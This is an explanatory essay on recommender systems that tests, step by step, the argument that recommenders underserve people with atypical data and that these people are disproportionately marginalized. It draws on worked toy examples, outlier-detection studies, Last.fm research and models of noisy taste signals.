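# Recommender systems, the tail of the data and marginalized people

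## How recommenders learn from data, and the argument in four steps

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each of its users. The items may be songs, products, social media posts, job openings or other people. Most recommender systems learn from records of past behaviour, and common tastes and well-known items fill most of those records. Some fairness researchers argue that people whose data are unusual are often already marginalized, and that software favouring the typical and the popular adds to their disadvantage. The argument applies both to people who receive recommendations and to the musicians, authors and sellers who depend on being recommended.

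### The records

Interaction data record which users clicked, played, bought or rated which items. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, separates explicit feedback, such as a like button or a rating out of five stars, from implicit feedback, where a click or purchase is taken as a sign of a preference the user never stated. Explicit feedback is clearer but scarce, because most people do not bother to rate things. People who rate items may also differ from those who don't, as the textbook chapter *Recommendation Systems* points out.

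Newer recommenders still depend on such records. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker built on a large language model, and the model has to train on what members play, abandon, thumb up or add to a list. Netflix members produce hundreds of billions of these events. Facts such as a user's age, job, location and marital status can also shape a social feed, according to Digital Journal's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026).

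Interaction data fits naturally in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly all the cells are blank, because no user interacts with more than a small fraction of a large catalogue. A blank may mean that the user has never come across the item, so it shouldn't be read as dislike. This matters a good deal for items that few people have seen.

### Predicting from people with similar records

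Collaborative filtering recommends to a user what people with similar records liked. In *GroupLens*, Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) built an early automated version for Usenet, a network of discussion boards, on the premise that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Their software gave each pair of readers a weight between −1 and 1 based on how closely their past ratings matched. In their worked example, Ken has agreed with Meg and tended to disagree with Lee. Meg rates a new article highly and Lee rates it poorly, and both ratings raise Ken's predicted score. The software made no prediction for an article that nobody had rated.

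Collaborative filtering needs no description of the items, which makes it very convenient but is also the source of a weakness. Content-based methods, the main alternative, match the features of an item (genre, actors, words in the text) to the features of things the user liked before. Stanford's *Recommender Systems and Collaborative Filtering* (2026), a set of lecture slides, says content-based methods can serve people with unique tastes, and lists trouble with unique tastes among the drawbacks of collaborative filtering.

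A small invented example shows how the problem arises. Six people use a music service that carries three chart songs and three lute pieces. A 1 marks an item the person has played.

| | Chart 1 | Chart 2 | Chart 3 | Lute 1 | Lute 2 | Lute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| Carla | 1 | | 1 | | | |
| Dev | | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Ema | 1 | | | 1 | 1 | |
| Finn | 1 | | | 1 | | 1 |
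| Total plays | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ema and Finn share an uncommon taste. A simple neighbour-based method first measures how similar each pair of users is, and a common choice of measure is cosine similarity. For a table of plays, this is the number of items both people have played, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers each has played. It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical records). Ema and Finn have two pieces in common and three plays each, so their similarity is 2/√(3×3), or 0.67. Ema and Ana have only Chart 1 in common, which gives 1/√(3×2), or 0.41.

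The method then scores each piece a user has not yet played by adding up the similarities of the neighbours who have played it. (Star ratings would call for an average of the neighbours' ratings, weighted by similarity, but when every entry is a 1, a plain sum is enough to rank the pieces.) Suppose first that all five other people count as neighbours. For Ema, Lute 3 scores 0.67, all from Finn. Chart 2 scores 0.82, with 0.41 each from Ana and Ben, so it ranks first. Ana and Ben share only one song with Ema, and almost everyone has played it, but their combined similarity exceeds Finn's.

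| | First place, five neighbours | Second place, five neighbours | First place, two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Chart 3 (1.00) | Lute 1 (0.82) | Chart 3 |
| Ben | Chart 3 (1.00) | Lute 1 (0.82) | Chart 3 |
| Carla | Chart 2 (1.50) | Lute 1 (0.82) | Chart 2 |
| Dev | Chart 1 (1.50) | none above zero | Chart 1 |
| Ema | Chart 2 (0.82) | Lute 3 (0.67) | Lute 3 |
| Finn | Chart 2 (0.82) | Lute 2 (0.67) | Lute 2 |

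The last column uses the same data and formula but counts only the two most similar people. Some users have ties for second neighbour, but the result is the same whichever way one breaks them. Ema and Finn now each get the lute piece that the other has played, and nobody else's first recommendation changes. So an uncommon taste can be predictable. Finn's was outweighed before because the formula counted more neighbours, and an engineer chooses that number.

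But without Finn's row, Lute 3 would have no plays, and the method could not recommend it to Ema under any setting. Real tables are so sparse that it is hard to find two people who have rated the same items, and harder for someone whose items few others have rated.

### Why the data have a long tail

The bottom row of the first table runs 5, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1. Real catalogues have the same shape on a far larger scale, with a few items receiving a great many interactions while many others, called the long tail, receive only a few each. The cutoff for the tail is a convention. *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the least frequent 80% of the catalogue in it. Popularity here means an item's number of interactions, as defined in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026), and does not measure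 quality.

Part of the skew would exist without any recommender. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, point out that some products are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised, and that some songs and films appeal to more people. Another part comes from how the data are generated and selected. Engineers may train the system on a subset of users who do not represent the rest. The records also partly reflect earlier recommendations, since people tend to look at, and then play or buy, items near the top of a list. This behaviour becomes the data for the next recommendations, creating a feedback loop.

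The long tail is also the reason recommenders exist. A bookshop with room for several thousand titles stocks what sells, and its customers never see the rest. An online seller can list millions but can show each visitor only a handful, so it has to choose which. *Recommendation Systems* retells the well-known story of *Touching the Void*, a mountain-climbing book that had sold modestly for years when another, *Into Thin Air*, appeared. Amazon's recommender detected that a few customers had bought both and began suggesting the older book to buyers of the newer one, and the older book eventually became the more popular of the two. Collaborative filtering can therefore lift an obscure item out of the tail, provided that some people's records link it to a better-known one.

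### Two sides that can lose

Users are worse off when their recommendations are poor. To measure how good a list is, researchers usually hide some of each person's interactions, have the system rank items using the rest, and check how high the hidden items rank. A standard score for this is nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). Each item the user liked gets a credit of 1/log₂(1 + position), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.50 for third. The score is the total credit divided by the highest total that any ordering could give. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the liked items fill the top of the list.

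Suppose Ema actually plays Lute 3 next, Finn plays Lute 2, and the other four play whatever the method ranked first for them. With five neighbours, the method scores 1 for each of those four people and 0.63 each for Ema and Finn. The average is a respectable 0.88, but Ema and Finn account for the whole shortfall. Offline tests also normally count an item without a recorded interaction as irrelevant, so a lute piece that Ema would have loved but never came across counts as a bad recommendation.

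Providers are the creators, sellers or others whose items the system recommends. They lose when their items get little exposure, which is the attention an item can expect from its positions in users' lists. With five neighbours, the lute pieces take none of the six first places, although they account for 4 of the 14 plays. With two neighbours, they take two. Exposure can bring income, as when a recommended song earns a royalty. On a recruitment platform the "items" are job applicants, and Rampisela notes that a low position there can deprive someone of a livelihood.

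A recommendation that helps a musician may not help the listener, and vice versa. The service could put Lute 1 at the top of Dev's list, which would help the lutenist, but nothing in Dev's record suggests that Dev would enjoy it. The listeners and musicians are also not the same people. A listener from a marginalized group (a group with less power, status or access in society) may like chart songs best, and a singer from such a group may be at the top of the charts. So evidence that atypical listeners get worse lists is not by itself evidence that marginalized musicians go unheard, or the reverse.

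### The argument

*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) summarizes much of the worry: interaction data may carry society's biases against historically marginalized groups, training on those data may amplify the biases, people with atypical tastes get poorer recommendations, and these problems raise questions of fairness. The full argument has four steps.

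1. People far from the common pattern in the data are disproportionately marginalized.
2. Systems fitted to do well on average serve these people worse.
3. Popularity bias (recommending popular items more than users' own tastes warrant), feedback loops and homogenization (a fall in variety across people) widen the gap.
4. The resulting disadvantage is discriminatory.

Providers are "far from the common pattern" if their items are in the long tail or have an unusual audience, and they are "served worse" if those items get less exposure than users' interest in them would justify.

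Each step can be true or false independently of the others. If the first is false and the next two are true, recommenders underserve people with unusual tastes, but that defect has no particular connection to marginalization. A false step also would not show that recommenders serve marginalized people well. A marginalized group can be large and entirely typical in a given dataset and still be served badly for another reason, for instance because a designer built the service for other people.

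The first step is a claim about both society and data. It has precedents in theories from disability studies and related fields, which hold that people farther from the norm face greater adversity. *Centering the Margins*, by Raman, Fleisig and Klein, draws on these theories. But the norm in them is social, which is different from a norm based on a table of plays. Ema and Finn are at the edge of the invented table, but it doesn't show whether they belong to a persecuted minority or teach at a conservatory.

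Whether the second step holds depends on what the builders optimize and what the data contain. With five neighbours, the invented service fails Ema and Finn. But an engineer who tuned it for the best average nDCG would choose two neighbours, which raises the average from 0.88 to 1, and the two lute listeners would then get recommendations as good as everyone else's. Optimizing for the average harms a minority only if serving the minority better would make recommendations worse for others, or if there is too little data on the minority to learn from.

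In the third step, recommendations change the data over time. Suppose Ema plays the top recommendation, Chart 2. Ema's similarity to Finn drops from 0.67 to 0.58, while the similarity to Ana and to Ben rises from 0.41 to 0.71. After this one play, Ema's two nearest neighbours are Ana and Ben, so even the setting that used to find Lute 3 no longer does. Feedback can also help the lute pieces. If Ana tries the second recommendation, Lute 1, the lute pieces gain a link to the majority's records, much as *Touching the Void* did. Which happens more often is an empirical question.

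The fourth step needs a moral or legal standard, which measurement can't supply. Klimashevskaia and colleagues warn against treating the recommendation of popular items as unfair in itself, since best-seller lists do the same and popular items are often good. Anyone who alleges unfairness has to name the norm that the system breaks. If they allege discrimination, they have to explain why a gap that follows taste or rarity wrongs people as members of a group, even though the software may have no record of anyone's group.

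## Are people at the edge of the data the marginalized?

Step 1 of the argument is that people far from the common pattern in the data are disproportionately marginalized. Testing this requires distinguishing four concepts. An atypical user has a record that differs markedly from most others, for whatever reason. An outlier is a data point that some formula places far from the rest, so the same person can be an outlier under one formula and not under another. A statistical minority is a group that makes up a small share of a given dataset. Whether a group is marginalized depends on its standing in society, which can't be determined from a table of plays.

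The formulas themselves can make these notions overlap. In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) simulated two groups of data points and found that the smaller one group was relative to the other, the more often outlier-detection software flagged its members. They warn against conflating "statistical and societal minorities". According to *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024), a group may be small in the data because it is small in the population, or because the people who collected the data failed to sample enough of it.

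"Disproportionately" also needs clarifying. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 100 of whom belong to marginalized groups. Of those 100, 20 have atypical records, compared with 45 of the other 900. Marginalized users are then four times as likely to be atypical (20% against 5%), and they make up 31% of the atypical users but only 10% of all users. Step 1 would be true of this service, even though more than two thirds of its atypical users would not be marginalized and 80 of the 100 marginalized users would have typical records.

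### Why distance from the norm might go with disadvantage

Raman and colleagues draw on an account from disability studies in which bodies and minds vary along a spectrum, and societies label part of that spectrum abnormal and exclude the people in it. The disability scholar Lennard Davis links the modern concept of normalcy to the rise of statistics. The sociologist Erving Goffman and others make related arguments about race, gender and sexual orientation.

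*AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018) follows the United Nations convention on disability rights in treating disability as a mismatch between the available infrastructure and a person's needs. This gives a mechanism for step 1. People build things for common needs, so those things don't work for people with uncommon needs. But the mechanism only applies where somebody has built something for the norm and a person's difference affects how well it works for them.

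*We Count*, a talk by Jutta Treviranus on disability and machine learning, takes the idea much further. Treviranus has spent decades asking people what they need to thrive and participate fully, and plots the answers as a "human starburst". About 80% of the needs fall in the central 20% of the space, and the other 20% are spread over the remaining 80%, so points near the edge are far from each other. Treviranus argues that predictions are highly accurate for people in the middle, inaccurate further out, and wrong at the edge. In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, Treviranus places disabled people and those who face several barriers at once at the edge.

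The shape of the starburst is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary random variation produces it too. In a two-dimensional bell curve, 80% of the points fall within 1.8 standard deviations of the centre. That circle has a fifth of the area of one with a radius of four standard deviations, which contains practically all the points. So the case depends on who is at the edge. Treviranus put the question to people met during a career in inclusive design, who are not a random sample, and gives no sample size in either account. The answers also concern needs rather than tastes, and an unmet need may leave someone unable to use a service at all, whereas an unusual taste may only result in a dull playlist.

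Treviranus also argues that the usual way of detecting bias, which compares a bounded group with a default, fails for disabled people because they have no common identifier in the data and share only their distance from the mean. Trewin offers some support for this. Disabilities vary so much in form and degree that a dataset may hold too few people with any one of them for software to find a pattern, and balanced data is harder to gather than it is for gender, race or age. But even if every disabled person were far from the mean, most people far from the mean might not be disabled, and step 1 is about the people far from the mean.

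In 2015 Treviranus tested models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections, using the case of a friend who propels a wheelchair backwards. All the models would have driven on and run the friend over. The developers suggested retesting after the models had been trained on more data about wheelchair users. On the retest, the models would have driven on with greater confidence, because people in wheelchairs move forward in the added data. This is an anecdote about early models, with no count of models or trials, but it illustrates how more data about a minority can help its typical members and leave an unusual member worse off.

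Trewin, Basson and colleagues, including Treviranus, are more guarded in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2019). They write that disabled people may be outliers in the data or may fit one of many very different subgroups. What makes someone an outlier depends on the application. It could be a stutter in speech recognition, or short stature in a medical model that uses height.

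### A test on toxicity classifiers

Raman and colleagues made an early attempt to test the idea with numbers. They studied toxicity classifiers, which score how abusive a comment is. They drew a sample of 20,589 from about 445,000 comments on independent news sites. Annotators had labelled the comments for abuse and for mentions of 24 demographic groups.

To find outliers they used Local Outlier Factor (LOF), a method that P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, lay out step by step. For each data point, LOF finds a set number of nearest neighbours and computes a local density, which is roughly the inverse of the average distance to them. It then divides the neighbours' average density by the point's own. A score near 1 means that the point is about as crowded as its neighbours. A score well above 1 means that it sits in a much emptier region. Raman and colleagues set the cutoff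 so that LOF marked 5% of comments, about 1,000, as outliers. They ran it once on the demographic labels, to find comments about unusual groups or combinations of groups, and once on the text, to find unusual wording. (A further run, on disagreement among annotators, turned up many comments that people widely saw as harmless.)

They then compared each classifier's mean squared error on outliers with its error on other comments. Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the classifier's score and the annotators' label. Perspective, a tool from the company Jigsaw, gives six scores. The other two classifiers, built on the language models ELECTRA and RoBERTa, give one each.

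| Score | Extra error on demographic outliers | Extra error on text outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity attack (Perspective) | 70.4% | 37.2% |
| Severe toxicity (Perspective) | 59.1% | 68.4% |
| Threat (Perspective) | 41.0% | 14.3% |
| Toxicity (Perspective) | 35.6% | 5.03% |
| Obscenity (Perspective) | 33.7% | 15.1% |
| Insult (Perspective) | 29.5% | 8.34% |
| Toxicity (ELECTRA) | 14.0% | 22.9% |
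| Toxicity (RoBERTa) | −2.06% | 35.2% |

Error was higher on outliers in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was the RoBERTa classifier, which did 2.06% better on demographic outliers but much worse on comments with unusual wording. Demographic outliers mentioned 3.7 identities on average, against 1.53 for other comments. For six of the 24 groups, including Hindus, bisexual people and people with physical disabilities, more than half of the comments mentioning them were outliers. Raman and colleagues conclude that people who belong to several marginalized groups may suffer compounded harm.

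This is much weaker evidence for step 1 than it looks, because the labels describe the people a comment mentions, and the dataset has no information about who wrote it. One of the demographic outliers they print is a comment that names Islam, Christianity, Hinduism, Buddhism and Judaism within a few lines while complaining about Muslims and immigration. A classifier's error on that comment could affect Muslims who read the site. But the comment is an outlier because it lists several religions, so it isn't evidence about whether marginalized people have unusual records.

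The method also turns comments with rare labels into outliers almost automatically. Raman and colleagues used LOF to compare each comment with its 4,000 nearest neighbours. More than half of the comments mentioning Hinduism were among the 1,000 or so outliers, so there can't have been many more than 2,000 such comments. Even if they were all very similar, LOF still had to compare each of them with many comments that didn't mention Hinduism. The gap between 3.7 and 1.53 identities has a similar explanation, since a comment that names four groups differs from most others in several labels at once. The gap nearly disappears (1.75 against 1.63) for the text outliers, which were identified without using the labels.

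Part of the extra error may simply reflect the severity of the abuse. Identity attacks were 86% more severe in the demographic outliers than elsewhere, which leaves a classifier more room for large errors. Raman and colleagues call the higher error on outliers unsurprising, because the training data contained fewer examples like them.

The choice of labels matters most. The annotators recorded race, gender, sexual orientation, religion and disability, and societies marginalize people on all of these grounds, so distance on those features will pick out mentions of marginalized groups. If the annotators had labelled comments for hobbies, the outliers would have been comments about rare hobbies.

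### Who the atypical users are

Recommender research has long called users who don't fit "grey sheep", and its definitions refer only to users' records, not to their social position. *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) applies the term to users who are unlike the majority. *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022) defines them more narrowly, as users who do not consistently agree or disagree with any group. Ema and Finn, the lute listeners in the invented music service, are unlike the majority but agree with each other, so only the wider definition covers them. *A session-based song recommendation approach involving user characterization* (2020) treats grey sheep as users with few neighbours and uses clustering to detect them.

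The best description of such users comes from Last.fm, a music platform. In *Support the underground*, Kowald, Muellner and colleagues (2021) took 12,814 users with similar amounts of listening and measured how closely each person's ranking of artists matched the ranking across all users. They then studied the 2,074 users with the weakest match, who fell into four subgroups based on the sound of the music they played.

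| Subgroup | Users | Average age | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rock, punk, hip-hop | 919 | 23.9 | 59.7 |
| Electronica | 642 | 24.6 | 56.6 |
| Folk | 369 | 27.6 | 57.2 |
| Ambient | 143 | 29.6 | 54.2 |

The errors are for the best of four algorithms, which predicted how much a user would play a track on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Mainstream listeners had an error of 54.8, about the same as the ambient listeners and clearly lower than the hard-rock listeners. The software therefore serves some atypical listeners better than others. The ambient listeners also played a lot of the other subgroups' music, while the hard-rock listeners mostly did not. Age is the only personal characteristic that Kowald and colleagues compare across the subgroups, and an average age of 24 or 30 is little evidence of marginalization.

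Treviranus's picture is partly right for musical tastes, because people at the edge do have little in common with each other. *Modeling Popularity and Temporal Drift of Music Genre Preferences*, by Lex, Kowald and Schedl, compared the 1,000 least mainstream Last.fm users in its data with the 1,000 most mainstream. On a scale where 1 means identical genre profiles, the average similarity was 0.69 between two of the most mainstream users and 0.12 between two of the least mainstream.

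People who are excluded can develop unusual tastes. Electronic dance music began mainly among Black and gay people who felt alienated by the mainstream, according to *The Hipster Paradox in Electronic Dance Music* (2022). In its early days, a listening history full of that music would have been some evidence of a listener's place in society. By 2019 the genre supported an industry worth 7.3 billion dollars. The music had moved to the middle of the data, whether or not the people who started it had gained any standing, so the same listening history would be much weaker evidence.

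### The answer depends on what one measures

Bauer and Schedl (2019), in *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures*, analysed about 53,000 Last.fm users from 47 countries and measured how close each person's taste was to the mainstream, both worldwide and within their own country. Finns who like the bands Stam1na and Kotiteollisuus have mainstream taste in Finland but niche taste worldwide. The comparison group alone determines whether they are atypical, but it would be odd to say that it also determines whether they are marginalized.

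Whether a person counts as mainstream also depends on the formula. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) reviews four definitions of a mainstream user. One uses average similarity to everyone else, another uses the popularity of what the user plays, and two use outlier detection. The table below shows how the choice of formula can change the result in the invented music service. The middle column gives each listener's average cosine similarity to the other five, the measure that *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (2024) uses. The last column treats all chart songs as one item and all lute pieces as another, so the comparison is by genre.

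| | Average similarity by song | Average similarity by genre |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Carla | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Dev | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Ema, Finn | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Comparing users by song makes Dev the least typical, even though Dev plays only chart music, because Dev hasn't played Chart 1 and everyone else has. Comparing them by genre makes Dev as typical as anyone and puts Ema and Finn at the edge.

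*Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* avoids the disagreement by using the accuracy of a user's recommendations as a proxy for how mainstream the user is. That may be practical for an engineer who wants to help badly served users, but it can't be used to test the argument, because it makes step 2 (that systems serve atypical people worse) true by definition.

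*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) examines a collection of face photographs in which many of the outliers were African Americans, who made up less than 15% of the images. But varied styles of hat also seem to have made some people outliers, and some groups looked over-represented among the outliers because their labels were wrong.

### Some hard cases

A wealthy collector of obscure jazz is an atypical user and an outlier on most measures. The collector may get terrible recommendations, and an engineer may have good reason to improve them. But wealthy jazz collectors are not a marginalized group, and a definition of marginalization that included them would be measuring taste.

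Women are about half of the population but a statistical minority in a mostly male dataset. P and Abraham work through a case with 75% men, as might occur at a technical college. If the distance formula tends to put people of the same sex close together, a man's nearest neighbours are mostly other men and are close by, while a woman's are more mixed and further away. A woman then gets a higher outlier score than a man whom people would consider equally unusual. If the features have nothing to do with sex, this effect disappears, even though women are still a minority. P and Abraham also describe a small group whose members a formula places close together in one corner of the data. LOF can miss these people because their nearest neighbours are each other.

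Poor people may be most of a service's users, in which case their tastes set the common pattern and rich users are atypical. On a global service, the same people, just as poor, might supply only a very small share of the data and be at its edge.

A blind listener who likes chart songs has a typical listening history. If the app doesn't work with a screen reader, it fails this listener badly, but no study of plays would reveal the problem. A log of settings might reveal it. Trewin and colleagues point out that a preference for large fonts can indicate a visual impairment, and that use of captions can go with deafness.

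Some people are missing from the data entirely, so their distance from others in it can't be measured. Treviranus mentions people who leave no digital traces because they are digitally excluded, and people whose records analysts delete as noise. Combining datasets can remove others. Trewin and colleagues give the example of matching photographs with fingerprints, which leaves out people who have no fingers. Absence can also make a service look better than it is. If a service treats a marginalized group so poorly that most of the group's unusual members leave, the remaining users look more alike, and a study of them will find less connection between being atypical and being marginalized.

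### What is left of step 1

Step 1 is unproven as a general claim about interaction data, and the hard cases show that it can fail in both directions. It is much more plausible that where exclusion changes the behaviour a system records, the people affected will appear among the atypical records more often than others do. This would be true even if the data contained no demographic labels because, as P and Abraham note, facts such as location, income and occupation partly reflect ethnicity, gender and religion.

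Some support for this comes from outside recommendation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a re-audit of a profiling system at the Dutch agency DUO. The auditors used a tool that looks for clusters of people whom an algorithm may treat unfairly, and gave it no demographic data. The clusters it flagged corresponded to groups that an earlier audit, based on country of birth and origin, had found to be at a disadvantage. But the tool looked for unfair treatment, which is different from distance from the average.

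An atypical record is a good reason to check how well a system serves someone, but it does not reliably show that person's place in society. Researchers do not yet know how often exclusion is reflected in what people play. Most of this research uses Last.fm data, which include country, age and gender for some users, but not income, race or disability.

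## Why accuracy on average can fail a minority

Step 2 of the argument is that systems fitted to do well on average serve people with atypical data less well. The theory behind it is about statistical minorities, so it applies to wealthy jazz collectors as much as to people society excludes.

Engineers usually train a model to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, over all the training data. If a minority supplies 10% of the data, that average is 0.9 times the majority's loss plus 0.1 times the minority's, so cutting the majority's loss by one point lowers the average as much as cutting the minority's by nine. The average loss can therefore be low while a small group's loss is high, which *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) calls representation disparity.

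In one of their examples, a model has to give everybody the same number. Suppose 90% of people want −1, 10% want 1, and each person's loss is the distance between the answer and what they want. The answer −1 gives the majority a loss of 0 and the minority a loss of 2, for an average of 0.2. Moving the answer 0.1 towards the minority would add 0.09 to the average and save only 0.01, so the best answer on average ignores the minority completely. The answer 0 would treat everyone alike, but with an average loss of 1. (If the loss is the squared distance, the best answer on average is −0.8, and the minority has at least some influence.)

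The minority does badly here only because the model must use one number for everyone. A model that could tell the groups apart and store two numbers would have a loss of 0 for every user, and the minority's small weight in the average wouldn't matter. So the argument holds only if there is also a limit on what the model can store, how much data there is, or how well the system can tell users apart.

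### Limited capacity

Many recommenders can represent only a limited number of patterns in people's tastes. A common form of collaborative filtering, matrix factorization, describes each user and each item with a list of numbers. It predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Longer lists let the model capture more separate patterns of taste. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (Togashi, Oka and colleagues, 2023) used lists of 512 numbers for a catalogue of 41,140 songs.

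Suppose 60 people have each played the same ten pop songs, 30 the same ten rock songs and 10 the same ten lute pieces, giving 600, 300 and 100 plays respectively. With lists of length one, the model that best reproduces the table captures only the pop listeners. With lists of length two, it also captures the rock listeners. It then reproduces 90% of the plays exactly, but predicts that nobody is interested in lute music, including the 10 people who play only that.

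In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) prove a general version of this result. In their model, two groups of users like entirely different items, and the recommender has enough capacity to learn the majority's patterns but none of the minority's. Every majority user then gets their favourite item, and every minority user gets a popular item they don't like. Real tastes overlap more than this, but the paper also extends the analysis to groups that share some preferences.

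Data from Last.fm show the same tendency for items. In *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023) approximated a table of listening records for 1,867 users and 1,529 artists by adding patterns one at a time, starting with the one that explained most. Halving the error in an artist's column took an average of 78 patterns for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. But some of the early patterns described only one popular artist. Such a pattern reproduces the artist's existing plays without helping to predict who else would like them, so limited capacity can hurt popular artists too.

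Extra capacity doesn't always help the minority. *Density Weighting for Multi-Interest Personalized Recommendation* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compared models that describe each user with one list of numbers and models that use several, so that each of a person's interests can have its own list. On artificial data with 50 items and five interests, the models with several lists did better when the interests were about equally common. As the data became more skewed, these models increasingly fitted the common interests, and their advantage almost disappeared. Giving more weight in training to items from sparse regions of the data restored much of that advantage. On three real datasets, this weighting improved both recommendations of rare items and overall accuracy.

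That last result matters for step 2 because it means that neglect of rare tastes is sometimes poor engineering that doesn't benefit the majority. A simulation by Fedorova and colleagues suggests the same. They trained a small language model on Goodreads records to recommend young-adult books, and it mostly offered popular titles to readers with niche tastes. They then altered the training data as if 80% of mainstream readers had deliberately added niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed.

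### Noisy signals of taste

*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) describes a recommender that has no capacity limit, has perfect information about the population as a whole, and is designed only to give users what they want. Minority users can still do badly, because the recommender has to infer each person's type from a noisy signal.

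A share α of users, less than half, belong to the minority type and the rest to the majority type. Everyone values their own type's content at 1 and the other type's at 0. The recommender receives one number s for each user, such as a summary of recent clicks. This number follows a bell curve centred on 0 for minority users and on 1 for majority users, with the same standard deviation κ, the noise level, for both. The recommender shows the content that the user is more likely to want, given s.

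By Bayes' rule, a user is at least as likely to be of the minority type when

α · exp(−s²/2κ²) ≥ (1−α) · exp(−(s−1)²/2κ²).

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that s² − (s−1)² equals 2s − 1, turns this into

s ≤ 1/2 + κ² ln(α/(1−α)).

The right-hand side is the cutoff. If the two groups were the same size, the logarithm would be 0 and the cutoff would be halfway between the two centres. When α is less than half, the logarithm is negative, so a user needs a score below 1/2 to get minority content. The shift grows with the square of the noise.

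For a minority of 10%, the results are as follows.

| Noise κ | Cutoff | Minority users who get their content | Majority users who get theirs | Minority content's share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 46.1% | 98.2% | 6.2% |
| 1 | −1.70 | 4.5% | 99.7% | 0.8% |

(These figures come directly from the cutoff. The formula for the share in Haupt's paper halves the logarithmic term by mistake. At κ = 0.5 it would give 12.2%, although the paper itself proves that the share cannot exceed 10% with this kind of noise.)

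At κ = 0.5 the cutoff is below 0, the centre of the minority's curve, so a user with a signal of exactly 0 gets majority content even though that signal is typical of the minority. Any given minority user is 7.4 times as likely as any given majority user to produce that signal, but there are nine times as many majority users, so a user who produces it is still more likely to belong to the majority.

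The recommender satisfies 93% of users overall, so it isn't making a mistake in the ordinary sense. Moving the cutoff to 1/2 would satisfy 84% of each group, which would help the minority a great deal but lower overall satisfaction to 84%. In the earlier six-person example, the two lute listeners could get better recommendations without anyone else getting worse ones. Here, helping the minority means worse recommendations for the majority, and only better information about individuals would avoid that.

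The system may get better information about a user over time. If a user's signals are independent and equally noisy, averaging four of them halves κ and averaging sixteen divides it by four. If κ is 1 for a single signal, a minority user's chance of getting the right content would rise from 4.5% after one signal to 92.7% after sixteen. The model therefore predicts that new and infrequent users get the worst service, and that the gap narrows as records grow. In practice the signals may not be independent, since people can click only on what the system shows them.

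### Noise that favours the minority

All of this assumes symmetric noise, meaning that the system is as likely to misread a minority user in any given way as to misread a majority user in the mirror-image way. Haupt proves that with symmetric noise the minority's content never gets more than the minority's share of the population, and that minority users never do better than majority users, but neither result holds without symmetry.

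Suppose 100 of a recommender's 1,000 users want lute music and 900 want chart songs, and the only signal is whether someone plays a lute piece in their first week. All 100 lute lovers do, and so do 100 of the chart fans, out of curiosity. Someone who plays a lute piece is therefore equally likely to want either kind of music. If the recommender breaks the tie in favour of lute music, 200 people get it, which is 20% of recommendations and twice the minority's share of the population. Every lute lover gets the right music, but only 800 of the 900 chart fans do (88.9%). With 99 curious chart fans instead of 100, lute music would be slightly more likely, so there would be no tie, and the result would be almost the same.

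The share of users shown minority content can be at most twice the minority's share of the population. The recommender shows this content only where at least half of the people giving a signal belong to the minority, so each majority user who gets it by mistake must be matched by at least one minority user who wants it. For the same reason, the majority's success rate in this example can't fall below 88.9% under any kind of noise. The minority's success rate can fall to zero, because everyone gets chart songs if the signal is worthless.

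The favourable case requires the minority's behaviour to reveal its tastes more clearly than the majority's does. This is plausible for devoted fans of a genre that few others try, but less so for people who share a device, use the service rarely or find little on it that suits them. If only half of the lute lovers played a lute piece in the first week and no chart fans did, the other lute lovers would get chart songs, while all the chart fans would get music they like. How well a service does for a group therefore depends on both the group's size and how clearly the available records reveal its members' tastes, and that clarity may differ from one service to the next.

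### When badly served users leave

An accuracy gap between groups can widen if people stop using a service that doesn't work for them. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled this in 2018. In each round of their model, a group consists of the users who stayed from the previous round plus some new arrivals, and the fraction who stay falls as the group's loss rises. The engineers then retrain the system on whoever is left.

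Suppose Haupt's recommender starts with 900 majority and 100 minority users at κ = 0.5, half of the people who get the wrong content leave after each round, and nobody joins. After two rounds, the minority has shrunk from 100 to 73 and then to 51, while the majority has lost fewer than 14 of its 900. As the minority's share falls, the cutoff moves further against it, and the proportion of minority users who get the right content drops from 46% to 40% and then to about a third. Meanwhile, the proportion of all remaining users who get the right content rises from 93% to almost 96%, so an engineer who watched only this average would think the service was improving.

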